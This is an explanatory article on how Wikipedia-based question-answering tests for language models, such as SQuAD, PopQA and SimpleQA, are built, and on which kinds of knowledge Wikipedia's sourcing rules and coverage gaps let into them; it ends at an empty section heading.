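# Language-model tests built from Wikipedia: which knowledge they favour and how their answers age

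## How question sets are made from Wikipedia

A question-answering test measures how much a language model knows about the world. A language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that learns from a very large body of text and then writes new text. The test is a list of questions, each with a reference answer, which is the answer that counts as correct. Researchers put the questions to the model and report the percentage of its replies that match the reference answers.

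A Wikipedia-grounded question set is a test whose questions come from Wikipedia or whose accepted answers must appear there. Several of the most used tests are of this kind, and the old ones remain in use for years. For example, the study *Knowledge After Collapse* (November 2026) used questions from Natural Questions (2019) and PopQA (2022).

Test makers choose Wikipedia mostly for practical reasons. Its licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text with attribution, so a team can publish a test together with the passages behind it. It is also broad. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, built a system that used only English Wikipedia and had 5,075,182 articles to work from after they removed index and disambiguation pages. Wikipedia also exists in many languages. Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), in *CUS-QA*, used the Czech, Slovak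 and Ukrainian editions, and their figures imply about 575,000, 255,000 and 1.4 million pages respectively. Finally, people can check every answer against a Wikipedia page.

Another reason for using Wikipedia applies only to language models. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests from Google, require a supporting Wikipedia page for every answer in their test of memory, because they assume that all developers train on Wikipedia. If a model gets such a question wrong, it probably saw the fact in training and failed to recall it. This assumption is reasonable but unconfirmed, since many developers do not publish their training data.

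Test-makers tend to rely on Wikipedia even when they have no rule about using it. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's SimpleQA, whose question writers could cite any web page. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. The next most common source, fandom.com, is cited for 410.

### Answering from memory and answering with search

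In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without search or supplied documents. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), for example, told every model to use "only your own training-time knowledge" and keep to three sentences. A closed-book score is supposed to measure what the model stored during training.

The alternative is retrieval, in which software finds documents and gives them to the model before it answers. A simple system built by Chen and colleagues compared the words and word pairs in the question with those in each Wikipedia article and picked the five closest articles. A neural network then read the five and marked the stretch of text most likely to be the answer. For questions from SQuAD, a large set from 2016, the five articles contained the answer 78% of the time, so the network could not find the answer to the other 22%.

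The two kinds of test can give very different pictures of the same model. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% on the memory test that Cheng and colleagues ran in 2025 and 73% on their search test. (The tests use different questions, so the gap is not a clean measure of what search adds.)

A single question set can also serve in both roles. SQuAD began as a reading test in which the model was given the relevant paragraph. Chen and colleagues withheld the paragraph and made their system search for it. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) removed the search as well and used SQuAD as a closed-book test. This reuse needs care because people wrote the questions while looking at the paragraph. One SQuAD question is "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" It can't be answered without the paragraph, which makes clear which university is meant, and "currently"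 refers to some time in or before 2016.

### Four ways to write the questions

The most direct method is to have a person read an article and write a question about it. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, ranked English Wikipedia's articles by PageRank, a score that rises with links from other well-linked pages. They took the top 10,000 and drew 536 of them at random. Crowdworkers in the United States and Canada then saw one paragraph at a time and had about four minutes to write up to five questions, highlighting the answer to each in the text. The article on the Ottoman Empire produced this item:

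> How many provinces did the Ottoman empire contain in the 17th century? (Answer: 32)

Libovický and colleagues adapted the method to local facts. Native speakers from Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine browsed their own Wikipedia from a random starting page and wrote questions that people at home could answer and most foreigners could not, such as which line of the Prague metro is the oldest. (Line C.)

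Natural Questions starts from the other end, with queries that people had already typed into Google. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, kept a query only if a Wikipedia page came up among the top five results. An annotator then read that page and marked the passage that answered the query and, where there was one, a short answer inside it. "Who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s" is the sort of query they began with. The memory test in FACTS also starts from what users ask, and its items keep the look of a search box:

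> kevin abstract hometown (Answer: Corpus Christi, Texas)

A third method needs no article at all. Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, is a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relationship and object: *Black* (a film), director, Sanjay Leela Bhansali. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, about 14,000 questions that a script made by dropping the subject of a triple into a ready-made sentence:

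> Who was the director of Black? (Answer: Sanjay Leela Bhansali)

PopQA has sixteen question templates. Six cover people (occupation, birthplace, father, mother, religion and sport), six cover creative works (genre, author, director, producer, screenwriter and composer), three cover places (country, capital and what the place is the capital of), and one covers colour. The script cannot produce a question outside this list, however many triples it draws.

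Templates also strip away context. PopQA includes the question "What is Michael Shelley's occupation?", with singer-songwriter as the reference answer. A model that retrieved the article on an applied mathematician of the same name gave his occupation instead and was marked wrong. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates a model's size from the obscure facts it can recall, reports an audit of 557 questions made from Wikidata. The audit led to 119 changes, including the removal of "In what year was Putnam founded?", because there are several Putnams. Before the audit, every Wikidata question at the test's two hardest levels asked for a founding year, which seems to have been an unplanned result of running the pipeline on obscure entries.

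The remaining method is to have a language model write the questions. The Russian search company Yandex describes a recent case in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). For one half of a test called WikiWebFacts, its staff picked articles from Russian-language online encyclopedias that often turn up in Yandex's search results. A language model extracted facts from them and wrote questions and answers, and human annotators checked that each pair was valid, unambiguous and true to the article. One item, in translation:

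> Which city gave the jalapeño pepper its name? (Answer: Xalapa)

A model can also combine articles in ways that few people would. For the search test in FACTS, Google's Gemini wrote a question asking for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers (5821). Because generating questions takes so little effort, a team can also do it repeatedly. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generates new questions from Wikipedia for each run, so there is no fixed list for a model to memorise.

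Whichever method the makers use, they settle three things before any model sees a question.

| Method | Pool of subjects | Form of the answer | Date of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person reads an article (SQuAD) | 536 heavily linked English articles | Words copied from the paragraph | The article text as of 2016 or earlier |
| A real query passes a filter (Natural Questions) | Google queries of eight words or more for which Wikipedia ranks high | One or more names or phrases, yes or no, or nothing | The page as the annotator saw it |
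| A script fills a template (PopQA) | Wikidata entries with one of sixteen relationships | The name of another Wikidata entry | Wikidata on the day of sampling |
| A language model writes (WikiWebFacts, encyclopedia half) | Encyclopedia articles common in Yandex's results | Usually a short phrase | The article text that the model read |

The question sets draw on a small part of Wikipedia. SQuAD uses 536 articles, about one in every 9,500 of the English articles that Chen and colleagues counted later that year. The selection is also far from random, because links, search rankings and search traffic favour subjects that already get attention. PopQA is a partial exception because it was designed to include obscure subjects, but it still gives popular ones extra weight so that there are enough of them to study.

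### Why the answers are short

Most entries in the answer column take the form they do because of how the tests are graded. A test with thousands of questions is only practical if software can mark it, and the easiest way to do that is to compare strings of letters. PopQA counts a reply as correct if one of the accepted answers appears in it word for word. This works well for an answer like "Sarajevo", but less well when a question has more than one right answer. Asked who produced the film *The Faculty*, GPT-3 named Elizabeth Avellan and Robert Rodriguez and was marked correct, since Rodriguez was the reference answer. When given a retrieved paragraph, the same model named only Avellan and was marked wrong. *A-VERT* (2025) notes that a correct answer can always differ from the one the test's designer expected.

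Rajpurkar and colleagues cite ease of evaluation as a benefit of SQuAD, because answers copied from the text are easier to evaluate than free writing. Libovický and colleagues found that crude measures of string overlap ranked models surprisingly well on their text questions, which they attribute to the large number of answers that are names.

SimpleQA takes the idea furthest by requiring every question to have "a single, indisputable answer". Wei and colleagues give the example of "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet", which has two correct answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so the writer has to ask which city or which company. Similarly, "when" has to become "what year" or "what date". These changes favour questions whose answers are proper names or numbers. They also make marking reliable. SimpleQA uses a language model as its grader, and when the researchers checked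 300 graded replies by hand, they disagreed with two.

Language models can also grade longer answers, but less dependably. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues gave an automatic judge a list of essential facts and had it check whether each reply covered them. Its agreement with human raters was 72, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The 298 out of 300 above is a different measure, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but test-makers who want trustworthy scores have a clear reason to keep answers short.

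In SimpleQA, 33% of the answers are dates, 24% are people and 15% are other numbers, for a total of 72%. The same three types make up only 33% of the answers in SQuAD, where another third are ordinary noun phrases such as "property damage". SQuAD's answers are also short, so shortness alone cannot account for the difference. The more likely cause is the combination of SimpleQA's rules. Each answer must be short, indisputable and permanent, and OpenAI's own models must get the question wrong in at least one of four attempts. The two teams classified their answers with different tools, so the exact percentages are not reliable for comparison, but the difference in tools is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

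Real questions often don't meet such rules. In Natural Questions, annotators found a short answer, or a yes or no, for 36% of the queries. Four experts reviewed a sample of the short answers and judged 33% to be correct but debatable. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept such answers and designed their scoring to account for the disagreement, but a test that requires indisputable answers has to exclude them.

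### The date of the copy and the date of the model

A snapshot is a copy of Wikipedia saved on a particular date. Chen and colleagues used the snapshot from 21 December 2016 and kept only the running text, which removed the lists. *When Not to Trust Language Models* took its retrieved paragraphs from a December 2018 snapshot, and the facts in CUS-QA date from late 2024. A reference answer taken from a snapshot reflects Wikipedia on that date, however long people use the test.

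A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model with a September 2023 cutoff that describes the Tokyo games of 2021 when asked about the latest Summer Olympics. That answer matches the model's training data, but by late 2024 it was wrong because the Paris games had taken place.

The correct answer to a time-sensitive question changes as the world changes. A model with an old cutoff can be marked wrong because the reference answer is newer than its training data. A model with a recent cutoff or access to search can also be marked wrong for giving the current answer if the reference answer is out of date. For example, CUS-QA includes a question about which Slovak television station airs *Tvoja tvár znie povedome*. The reference answer, Markíza, is correct only while the show stays on that channel.

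Many test-makers deal with this by refusing changeable facts. Wei and colleagues had their writers pin questions about television series to a season, and every question had to be answerable as of 31 December 2023. For the search test in FACTS, three raters had to agree that the answer was unlikely to change within five years. *Knowledge After Collapse* removes volatile questions from the older sets before using them. These precautions do keep a test valid for longer. They also throw out most questions about prices, opening hours and who is in charge now, so protecting the answers from ageing makes the coverage narrower. (Coverage here means which subjects and kinds of fact a source or question set contains, and in what proportions.)

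### One town, several kinds of knowledge

One SimpleQA question asks in which year the municipality of Sonsón, in the Colombian department of Antioquia, was founded. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) highlights this question because it suits the test well: the founding has an official, recorded date, so a grader can mark an answer right or wrong. Histories of the place from before it became a municipality do not fit the question in the same way.

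Institutional knowledge consists of facts that an organisation records and publishes, such as Sonsón's founding year, its mayor's name, its boundaries and its census count. Everyday knowledge is what people know from ordinary life and seldom write down in a form that anyone could cite. It includes where people in Sonsón swim and what they call their market in conversation, as well as habits, foods, prices and household practices. Local knowledge is common in one place and rare elsewhere. All of these facts about Sonsón are local, including the institutional ones.

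The categories overlap, and some facts can move between them. If the town opens a public pool and puts up a plaque, part of the answer about swimming becomes institutional. If a newspaper prints the market's nickname, an encyclopedia can cite the newspaper for it. Researchers have no standard way to label questions by these categories. Wei and colleagues sort theirs by topic and type of answer, while Libovický and colleagues use topic and the kinds of name that occur. Zahra and colleagues wrote a six-part scoring scheme and say that a different scheme would give different findings. Any figure for the share of institutional questions in a test therefore depends partly on who labelled them.

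A score from a question set built from Wikipedia can mislead in two ways. If most of the questions ask for facts such as founding years, a high score is weak evidence that the model knows about ordinary life in Sonsón, or anywhere else. The reference answers are also fixed at one date, so as they age they can make a model look worse or better than it is.

Makers of these tests have raised the coverage problem. Kwiatkowski and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that choosing Wikipedia might introduce biases. Libovický and colleagues, who built CUS-QA to test knowledge of local facts, list "potential biases toward formal, institutional knowledge" among its limitations. They did not measure the bias or its effect on models' scores.

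## What Wikipedia's rules admit and what they leave out

Before a fact can become a reference answer in SQuAD or Natural Questions, someone has to add it to a Wikipedia article and other editors have to leave it there. Anyone can add or delete a sentence, and editors who delete one usually cite a rule. The English Wikipedia rules that most directly affect which facts survive are verifiability, no original research and notability.

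Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as it stood in April 2024, requires every statement in an article to rest on a reliable published source, however sure the editor is that it's true. "Published" means available to the public in some form, which includes documents in open archives and inscriptions on tombstones. The source can be in any language, behind a paywall, or on paper in a single library. Blogs, forum posts and social media mostly don't qualify, because nobody except the author has checked them.

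Wikipedia's no original research policy bars editors from adding material from personal experience or combining two published claims to reach a conclusion found in neither source. Editors may use primary sources, meaning accounts from close to an event, such as diaries, interviews and census results, but only for plain descriptive statements that any educated reader could check.

Notability determines whether a subject gets its own article. Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, which leaves more room for exceptions than a policy would, a subject normally needs significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of it. Passing mentions and press releases don't count. The guideline describes Wikipedia as a "lagging indicator", meaning that a subject must receive attention elsewhere before it gets an article. The guideline applies only to subjects, so a fact too small for its own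 article can still be included in another.

### A founding date and a fishing practice

Sonsón, the Colombian municipality from the SimpleQA question, easily qualifies for a Wikipedia article. Under Wikipedia's notability guideline for geographic features, editors typically presume that a legally recognised populated place is notable, even if hardly anyone lives there. An unofficial neighbourhood gets no such presumption and needs real coverage in several independent sources, however many people live in it. The town's founding year then needs a published source, such as a history book or a government publication. Even if the only source were a founding decree in a public archive, an editor could cite it, because reading a date off a document takes no interpretation.

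Suppose that people in a river village set their fish traps at one bend in the week after the first rains, and that they learned this from their parents. The practice fails Wikipedia's verifiability rule because nobody has published it. Notability isn't an obstacle, since the practice needs only a sentence in the article on the village. An editor who grew up there and has set the traps for thirty years can't cite her own memory. A video she posts of her uncle explaining the practice would be a self-published source, and writing up what several neighbours told her would be original research.

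The practice becomes admissible once an anthropologist describes it in a journal or a newspaper runs a proper feature on it, even though the fishing itself hasn't changed. The rules select facts by whether a certain kind of publisher has recorded them, and only indirectly by subject or by how many people know them. Until then, a test-maker who works from Wikipedia has no source for the trap question.

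### The Oral Citations project

In 2011 a small team tried to get facts like this one into Wikipedia through the Oral Citations project. Achal Prabhala, an adviser to the Wikimedia Foundation, ran the project with money from the foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site. He started from the gap in book publishing between countries. According to the Centre for Internet and Society's *People are Knowledge*, in 2005 the United Kingdom published one book for every 372 people, South Africa one for every 7,869 and India one for every 11,371. Britain published about thirty times as many books per person as India. An Indian or South African editor who wants to write about something local will therefore often find that no citable source exists, or that it is in a library without an electronic index.

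The team worked in Hindi, Malayalam and Northern Sotho. They interviewed people in person in Ga-Sebotlane, a village in Limpopo province, South Africa, and by phone in Kannur, Kerala. They put the recordings and transcripts on Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's sister site for media files, and then wrote articles that cited them. Brewing beer from marula fruit is an example of the kind of knowledge involved. Many women in Limpopo are expert at it, as Chokkapan S (2012) noted in *Wiki goes the oral citation way*.

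Ford's *Ethnographies of the Digitally Dispossessed* follows what happened to one of the articles, which was about surr, a children's game from the villages of northern India. Two teams of four play on a rectangle divided into quarters, and the attackers try to get through the other three quarters without a defender touching them. The article took its rules from recorded interviews with two Indian public servants about their own experience of the game.

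Some editors opposed using the recordings as sources. In February 2012, one objected on the English Wikipedia noticeboard for disputes about sources that the man in the recording was "simply a layperson, who has played a game of unknown notability". Another pointed out that Prabhala was not a professional ethnographer. Opponents put warning tags on the article, deleted text and removed the links to the recordings. Fourteen editors joined a discussion on Wikimedia's main mailing list, which ended within a week without agreement. The article survived, but ten years later it was still thin, and its only linked citation was a newspaper story about surr. Ford openly sides with the project, and her reading of the opponents' motives is open to dispute. However, the quotations come from public archives, and keeping the newspaper citation while removing the recordings of players closely fits the written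 policy.

Wikipedia's position has moved little since then. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects* (second draft, 2020) calls the place of oral knowledge "an open point for discussion", and the verifiability policy of April 2024 contains no exception for it. The policy on original research lets editors transcribe speech from audio and video sources, but whether they can use a recording depends on who published it and whether anyone independent checked it.

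OpenSpeaks Archives, a digital archive with material in nearly 20 languages of India, Nepal and Sri Lanka, is now trying to supply that check. In March 2026 it released a framework for citing oral history. According to its *Language Documentation Field diary* (2026), a recording should come with details of its origin, a review by members of the language community, and time-coded transcripts in more than one language. One example is an interview in Juray, a language with about 25,000 speakers, in which a farmer describes using India's biometric identity system. OpenSpeaks considers the recording usable as a citation in Wikipedia articles.

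That is an advocate's judgement, and English Wikipedia's editors remain free to reject the recording. The framework is also on Meta-Wiki, the coordination site that opponents in 2012 dismissed as irrelevant to English Wikipedia. OpenSpeaks had a more promising plan to sign an agreement in 2026 with a German public archive. The archive would keep the recordings permanently and give them stable identifiers. Documents in public archives already count as published, so this could work without changing the policy. The interviews would still be primary sources, so editors could use them only for plain description.

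### The case for the rules

The rules have good reasons behind them, and the notability guideline gives several: editors need enough material to write a whole article, they need more than one author's view of a subject, and they want to avoid passing on gossip and hoaxes. On the mailing list in 2012, Ziko van Dijk, a long-standing Wikimedia volunteer with a doctorate in history, argued that what one person describes may be true of his own surroundings and false elsewhere, and that people misremember. He thought somebody had to collect and compare several accounts, and that this was a scholar's job.

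This matters even more for a test than for an encyclopedia, because a reference answer is useful only if a person who doubts it can look it up. Suppose two families in the river village disagree about which week to set the traps. If a test-maker took the answer from one family, they would mark models wrong for agreeing with the other, and nobody outside the village could tell. The requirement that keeps the fishing practice out also makes it possible to grade answers about the year Sonsón was founded.

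Ting Chen, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, replied to van Dijk that scholars have limited capacity and cannot pay attention to everything. This is a fair point, but knowledge can be lost before a scholar publishes it. Taukeer Alam, a speaker of Van Gujjari, a vulnerable language of northern India, described such a loss in an interview with Panigrahi (2026), in *Language documentation needs community rights, consent, and recognition*. When Alam tried to translate some folk songs he had transcribed, he found that the people who understood them had died and the remaining singers knew only the sounds.

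Still, van Dijk's objection holds for claims about what a whole community does. A recording shows that one person said something, but it takes more work to show that a practice is common. The objection is weaker for subjects like the rules of surr, where two or three independent players could settle most points. The Centre for Internet and Society proposed roughly this approach, using several speakers and a range of viewpoints for each claim.

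Some everyday knowledge is missing from Wikipedia because nobody bothered to record it, but some is missing because the people who have it choose not to share it. Alam told Panigrahi that some medicinal knowledge and rituals are private or belong to the whole community, and that he worries others will exploit them once they are published.

### Popular subjects, institutional facts

Wikipedia has many articles on sport, music, television and games, as well as on mayors and municipalities. English Wikipedia has a separate notability guideline for films, and one of the general guideline's examples of a sensible article is "Music of the Final Fantasy VII series", about the soundtracks of a group of video games.

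"Institutional" therefore describes the kind of source and the kind of fact better than the topic. Ford compares surr with cricket. Both are games that people play in fields for fun, but cricket has governing bodies, scorecards and two centuries of newspaper reports. Its Wikipedia article has a detailed box of key facts, including when and where people first played it. Surr had no such box and only a thin entry in Wikidata. A script like PopQA's would generate many questions about cricket and almost none about surr.

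The same goes for facts within a subject. The air date of a television episode is institutional knowledge because a broadcaster set and published it, even though only fans care about it. Household subjects do get into Wikipedia once somebody has written about them, but a question may then be about the part that is easiest to document. For example, the WikiWebFacts question about the jalapeño is about the pepper's name rather than its use in cooking.

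Counting topics doesn't show how institutional a question set is. If half the questions are about films and football, the set might look like a test of ordinary interests but still consist almost entirely of questions about credits, dates and scores.

### Who and where: audits of coverage

The written rules are only one cause of gaps. Editors also choose what to write about, and their sources have gaps of their own. Audits measure the combined result. (Missing coverage is a separate problem from political slant in wording, over which Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger has campaigned, as Bri, Smallbones and colleagues (2026) report in *An exclusive club*, and a question whose answer is a year or a name carries much less of that.)

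Gender is the best-measured imbalance in Wikipedia's coverage. WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write biographies of women, uses database queries to track the share of biographies that are about women. On 20 June 2026, the share was 20.38% of the 2,135,812 biographies on English Wikipedia. The project's retrospective figure for October 2014 was 15.53%. *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia* (Koren, 2025) reports that other language editions seem to be at least as lopsided.

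The overall share changes slowly partly because there are already so many biographies. On 14 March 2026, Women in Red counted 430,722 women among 2,119,863 biographies. Comparing that with the June figure implies that women made up about 29% of net additions over those three months, which is well above their share of existing biographies but well below half.

Wikidata does somewhat better. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) put women at 28.1% of the people in the database, which is 0.57 times their share of the population. For a group that includes nonbinary people, the ratio was 0.02, though this is hard to measure because many people never state their gender in public. The study describes its 28.1% as a close match to a 2021 figure of 22%, but a six-point gap is not that close, and it could reflect real change or a different way of counting.

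A share of 20% doesn't by itself show that editors treat women unfairly. Most of the generals, bishops and cabinet ministers in the historical record were men, so even an encyclopedia that followed its sources perfectly would have more articles about men. To separate this effect from editors' bias, researchers have to compare people with similar careers. Older studies of this kind mostly found a bias against women. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of research on Wikipedia, summarizes them as finding that women and people of colour are less likely to have articles than similarly notable white men. *Women's Wikipedia pages are more likely than men's to be nominated* (Fortune, 2021) reports a related finding about nominations for deletion.

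A newer study suggests the opposite, at least in one profession. It covered 2,104 women and 3,721 men who held tenured or tenure-track posts in biology at 146 American research universities in 2024. Wikipedia had biographies of 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men, according to Women in Academia Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026). Men had better coverage until 2018, and the pattern reversed from 2022. PsyPost, in *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*, links the change to volunteer editors affiliated with Women in Red, who wrote 78 of the biographies.

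American biology professors are a narrow group, so this result doesn't overturn the older findings for everyone else. But it shows that a few dozen articles by determined volunteers can reverse a gap in a small field under the existing rules. A similar drive could not have helped the game surr, which mostly lacked the published sources that the women already had. More than nine in ten of the professors, men and women alike, had no article.

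If a script picked people for a test at random from English Wikipedia, about four in five would be men. Test-makers rarely pick at random, so the share of men in any given test could be higher or lower.

Evidence on places is older and vaguer. The studies that Ford cites for a tilt towards the global North date from 2014 and 2015. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, reports that Wikidata typically has more material on Western cultures, and of better quality, than on others. The review leaves open how much of this imbalance Wikidata inherited from Wikipedia. The 2026 audit of people in Wikidata also cites earlier findings that citizens of Western Europe and North America are over-represented. These findings all show a tilt in the same direction, but none gives a current figure for its size.

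Coverage differs greatly between languages. The review quotes an earlier finding that eleven languages account for half of Wikidata's content and that "most languages have close to no coverage". The 2026 audit found unexpected critical gaps in Hindi and Bengali, which a shortage of speakers can't explain. According to the Centre for Internet and Society, Wikipedia had about 65,000 articles in Hindi for 250 million speakers, 15,000 in Malayalam for 40 million, and 600 in Northern Sotho for 5 million around the time of the Oral Citations project. These counts are more than a decade old, so they are useful only as history.

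The Centre also noticed that, despite the rules, many articles in these three editions had no citations, especially those on local subjects. Their editors had written down what people around them knew, and nobody had removed it. Everyday knowledge can get into a small edition this way, but a test-maker who draws a question from such a page has no published source to check the answer against.

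## Counts of what the questions ask

Wikipedia's gaps limit what a test-maker can take from it, but finding out which questions end up in a test requires reading and counting them. Researchers have examined OpenAI's SimpleQA more closely than any other question set. Its rules never required writers to use Wikipedia, so any lean towards encyclopedias must come from the writers' habits and the rules for acceptable answers.

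### How OpenAI chose SimpleQA's questions

OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write the questions. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Another asks what day Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold (23 October 2018). For each question, the writer linked to a page that supported the answer. A second person answered the question without seeing the first answer and added one to three more links. According to Wei and colleagues, a question survived only if the two answers matched, the second person agreed that the answer was indisputable and permanent, and the links led to at least two different websites.

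SimpleQA's two-website condition is stricter than Wikipedia's rules in one respect. Wikipedia accepts a source that exists only on paper in one library, but a fact found only in that source would not qualify for SimpleQA. Facts about awards and record certifications easily meet the condition.

The checks produced accurate answers. A third person answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the reference answer 94.4% of the time. After reviewing the mismatches by hand, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. Some were ambiguous, and reputable sources disagreed on the answers to others. For example, Wikipedia and history.com give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

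A low score on SimpleQA does not show that a model is generally inaccurate, because the test's writers kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, had got wrong. GPT-4o answered only 38% of the final set correctly. The Decoder (2024), a technology news site, had to correct an article that treated such results as a measure of the models' general accuracy. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gives the test's narrow scope as its main limitation, and OpenAI never presented these hard, easily checked questions as a fair sample of what there is to know.

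### Where the answers come from

In September 2026, Zahra and colleagues published an audit of all 4,326 questions and the 15,401 links attached to them. Encyclopedias, including Wikipedia and Britannica, are the main source for 72.8% of the questions and for 82.9% of those whose answer is a date. English Wikipedia alone accounts for 39.6% of the links. These figures are consistent with OpenAI's count of the questions that have Wikipedia among their sources.

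These counts are the most dependable results in the audit, because the questions and links are public and anyone can repeat the count. Two of the other source figures look doubtful. The audit puts community and social sources at under 0.1% of main sources, but in OpenAI's count almost a tenth of the questions cite fandom.com, where fans write the pages. Either fan sites are almost never the main source, or the audit puts them in another category.

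The other doubtful figure is the share of English-language sources. The audit classifies 59.4% of the links as English-language sources other than Wikipedia, and 1.0% as Wikipedia in other languages. English Wikipedia's 39.6% brings the total to 100%, which leaves no foreign-language pages outside Wikipedia. That is hard to believe of a test with more than a hundred questions about Colombian towns. The 59.4% probably includes all links outside Wikipedia, whatever their language.

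Nobody has yet sorted all 4,326 SimpleQA questions into institutional and everyday knowledge. The sources, the answer types and the published examples all suggest that institutional knowledge dominates, but they don't give a percentage. Even the solid figures can't be read as a count of institutional questions, because an encyclopedia also records facts about people's private lives. One SimpleQA question, for example, asks whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. The topic labels don't separate the two kinds of knowledge either. Science and technology make up 19% of the questions, politics 16%, art 12% and television 7%, but there is no label for food, housework or daily routine. Any questions about those would probably fall mostly under "other", which holds 10.5%.

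### The Colombian municipalities

SimpleQA has 128 questions about Colombia, and 117 of them, or 2.7% of the test, ask for the founding date of a municipality. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) had already reported 119 such questions in SimpleQA.

The cluster of questions about Colombia makes SimpleQA look more international than it is. Zahra and colleagues found that 362 questions (8.4%) refer to the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Without the Colombian questions, 234 (5.4%) remain. Counting questions by country would suggest that SimpleQA covers Colombia well, although nearly all its questions about the country concern one column of an administrative register.

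The audit traces the 117 questions to a single contributor but doesn't explain how. Haas and colleagues note that OpenAI released no identifiers for its question writers. They suspect that many of the similar questions share an author. This is only a guess, but a sensible one, since several people seem unlikely to have taken up this subject independently.

One person's hobby could change the ranking of close competitors. A model that knew all 117 dates would score 2.7 percentage points higher than an otherwise equal model that knew none, and GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 were only about half a point apart on SimpleQA in 2025. The actual effect may be much smaller. When Haas and colleagues used a measure of similarity in meaning to remove near-duplicates, they dropped questions such as the founding years of Motavita (1816) and Turbo (1840), and the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 54.3 to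 54.4. They also favoured harder questions at that step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing near-duplicates, but it shows no sign of a large distortion for that model.

### A score for cultural narrowness

The rest of the audit depends on a scoring scheme that Zahra and colleagues designed. They took its principles from culturally responsive evaluation, a branch of evaluation research concerned with whose knowledge and values an assessment represents. Each question scores 0, 1 or 2 on each of six dimensions, for a maximum of 12. A higher total means a narrower question.

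| Dimension | A question gets 2 if | Average score | Agreement between raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western reference | It makes sense only within a Western framework | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Access to evidence | Only English archives can answer it | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Single truth | It demands exactly one answer | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Individual framing | It presents an individual as the sole agent | 0.07 | −0.24 |
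| Global South | The Global South is absent or appears as a colonial creation | 0.08 | −0.40 |
| Oral knowledge | Only written archives can answer it | 0.18 | 0.76 |

The average total was 1.78, and more than half of the questions got the lowest total given, 1. Date questions had the worst average, 2.30. Eight questions reached 7, including one that asks what year Fazal Ilahi Chaudhry, a former president of Pakistan, became Speaker of the National Assembly.

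Software assigned these scores using simple rules. To check the scheme, one of the audit's authors and a volunteer assistant rated 52 of the questions by hand. The last column of the table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance, and a negative value means the raters disagreed more than expected by chance. Two of the six values are negative, even after the raters met to reconcile their differences. Zahra and colleagues accept that these two dimensions need more work.

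The other rows are unreliable too, despite good agreement between people, because the software's scores often contradict the scheme's own definitions. OpenAI required every SimpleQA question to have exactly one answer, so every question should get 2 for "single truth", but the software gave 76% of them 0. A question in which the Global South is absent should also get 2 on that dimension. More than nine in ten questions never mention it, yet 92.1% got 0. Applying these two definitions literally would roughly triple the average. Zahra and colleagues say that their software probably scored too low, but an error this large makes the average of 1.78 unusable as a measurement.

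The same problem undermines the audit's finding about regions. Questions about the Global South outside Colombia averaged 1.60, against 0.83 for the Global North, on a version of the score that evidently leaves out "access to evidence". The audit takes this gap as evidence that the trouble is not due to just one contributor. But the software gave a point on the "Global South" dimension to 7.9% of all questions, close to the 8.4% that mention the region. If these are mostly the same questions, that point alone could account for the gap.

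"Access to evidence" has a different fault. Every question got a score of 1, which means that the sources are mainly English but alternatives exist. The abstract instead claims that every question "requires English-language archival verification", which is much closer to the definition of a 2. The human raters don't seem to have found the dimension so uniform, since alpha can't be calculated unless some scores differ. The software also gave a 1 to all 600 user prompts that the audit drew from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, although almost a quarter of those prompts were not in English.

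The audit's main comparison depends on this constant. To show that their scheme can recognise a culturally broad test, Zahra and colleagues wrote 50 questions, ten each on oral traditions, the history of the Global South, non-Western science and mathematics, community knowledge, and contested subjects. The set averaged 0.64 against SimpleQA's 1.78, a difference the audit reports as a large effect. But all 50 questions got 0 for access to evidence, while every SimpleQA question got 1. Without that dimension, the averages are 0.64 and 0.78. With 50 questions in one group, a difference of 0.14 is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

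The team also wrote the comparison questions knowing how the scheme worked, which they list as a limitation. The audit doesn't report how any model answered them, so even if the comparison set is broader, nobody knows whether models would do worse on it.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

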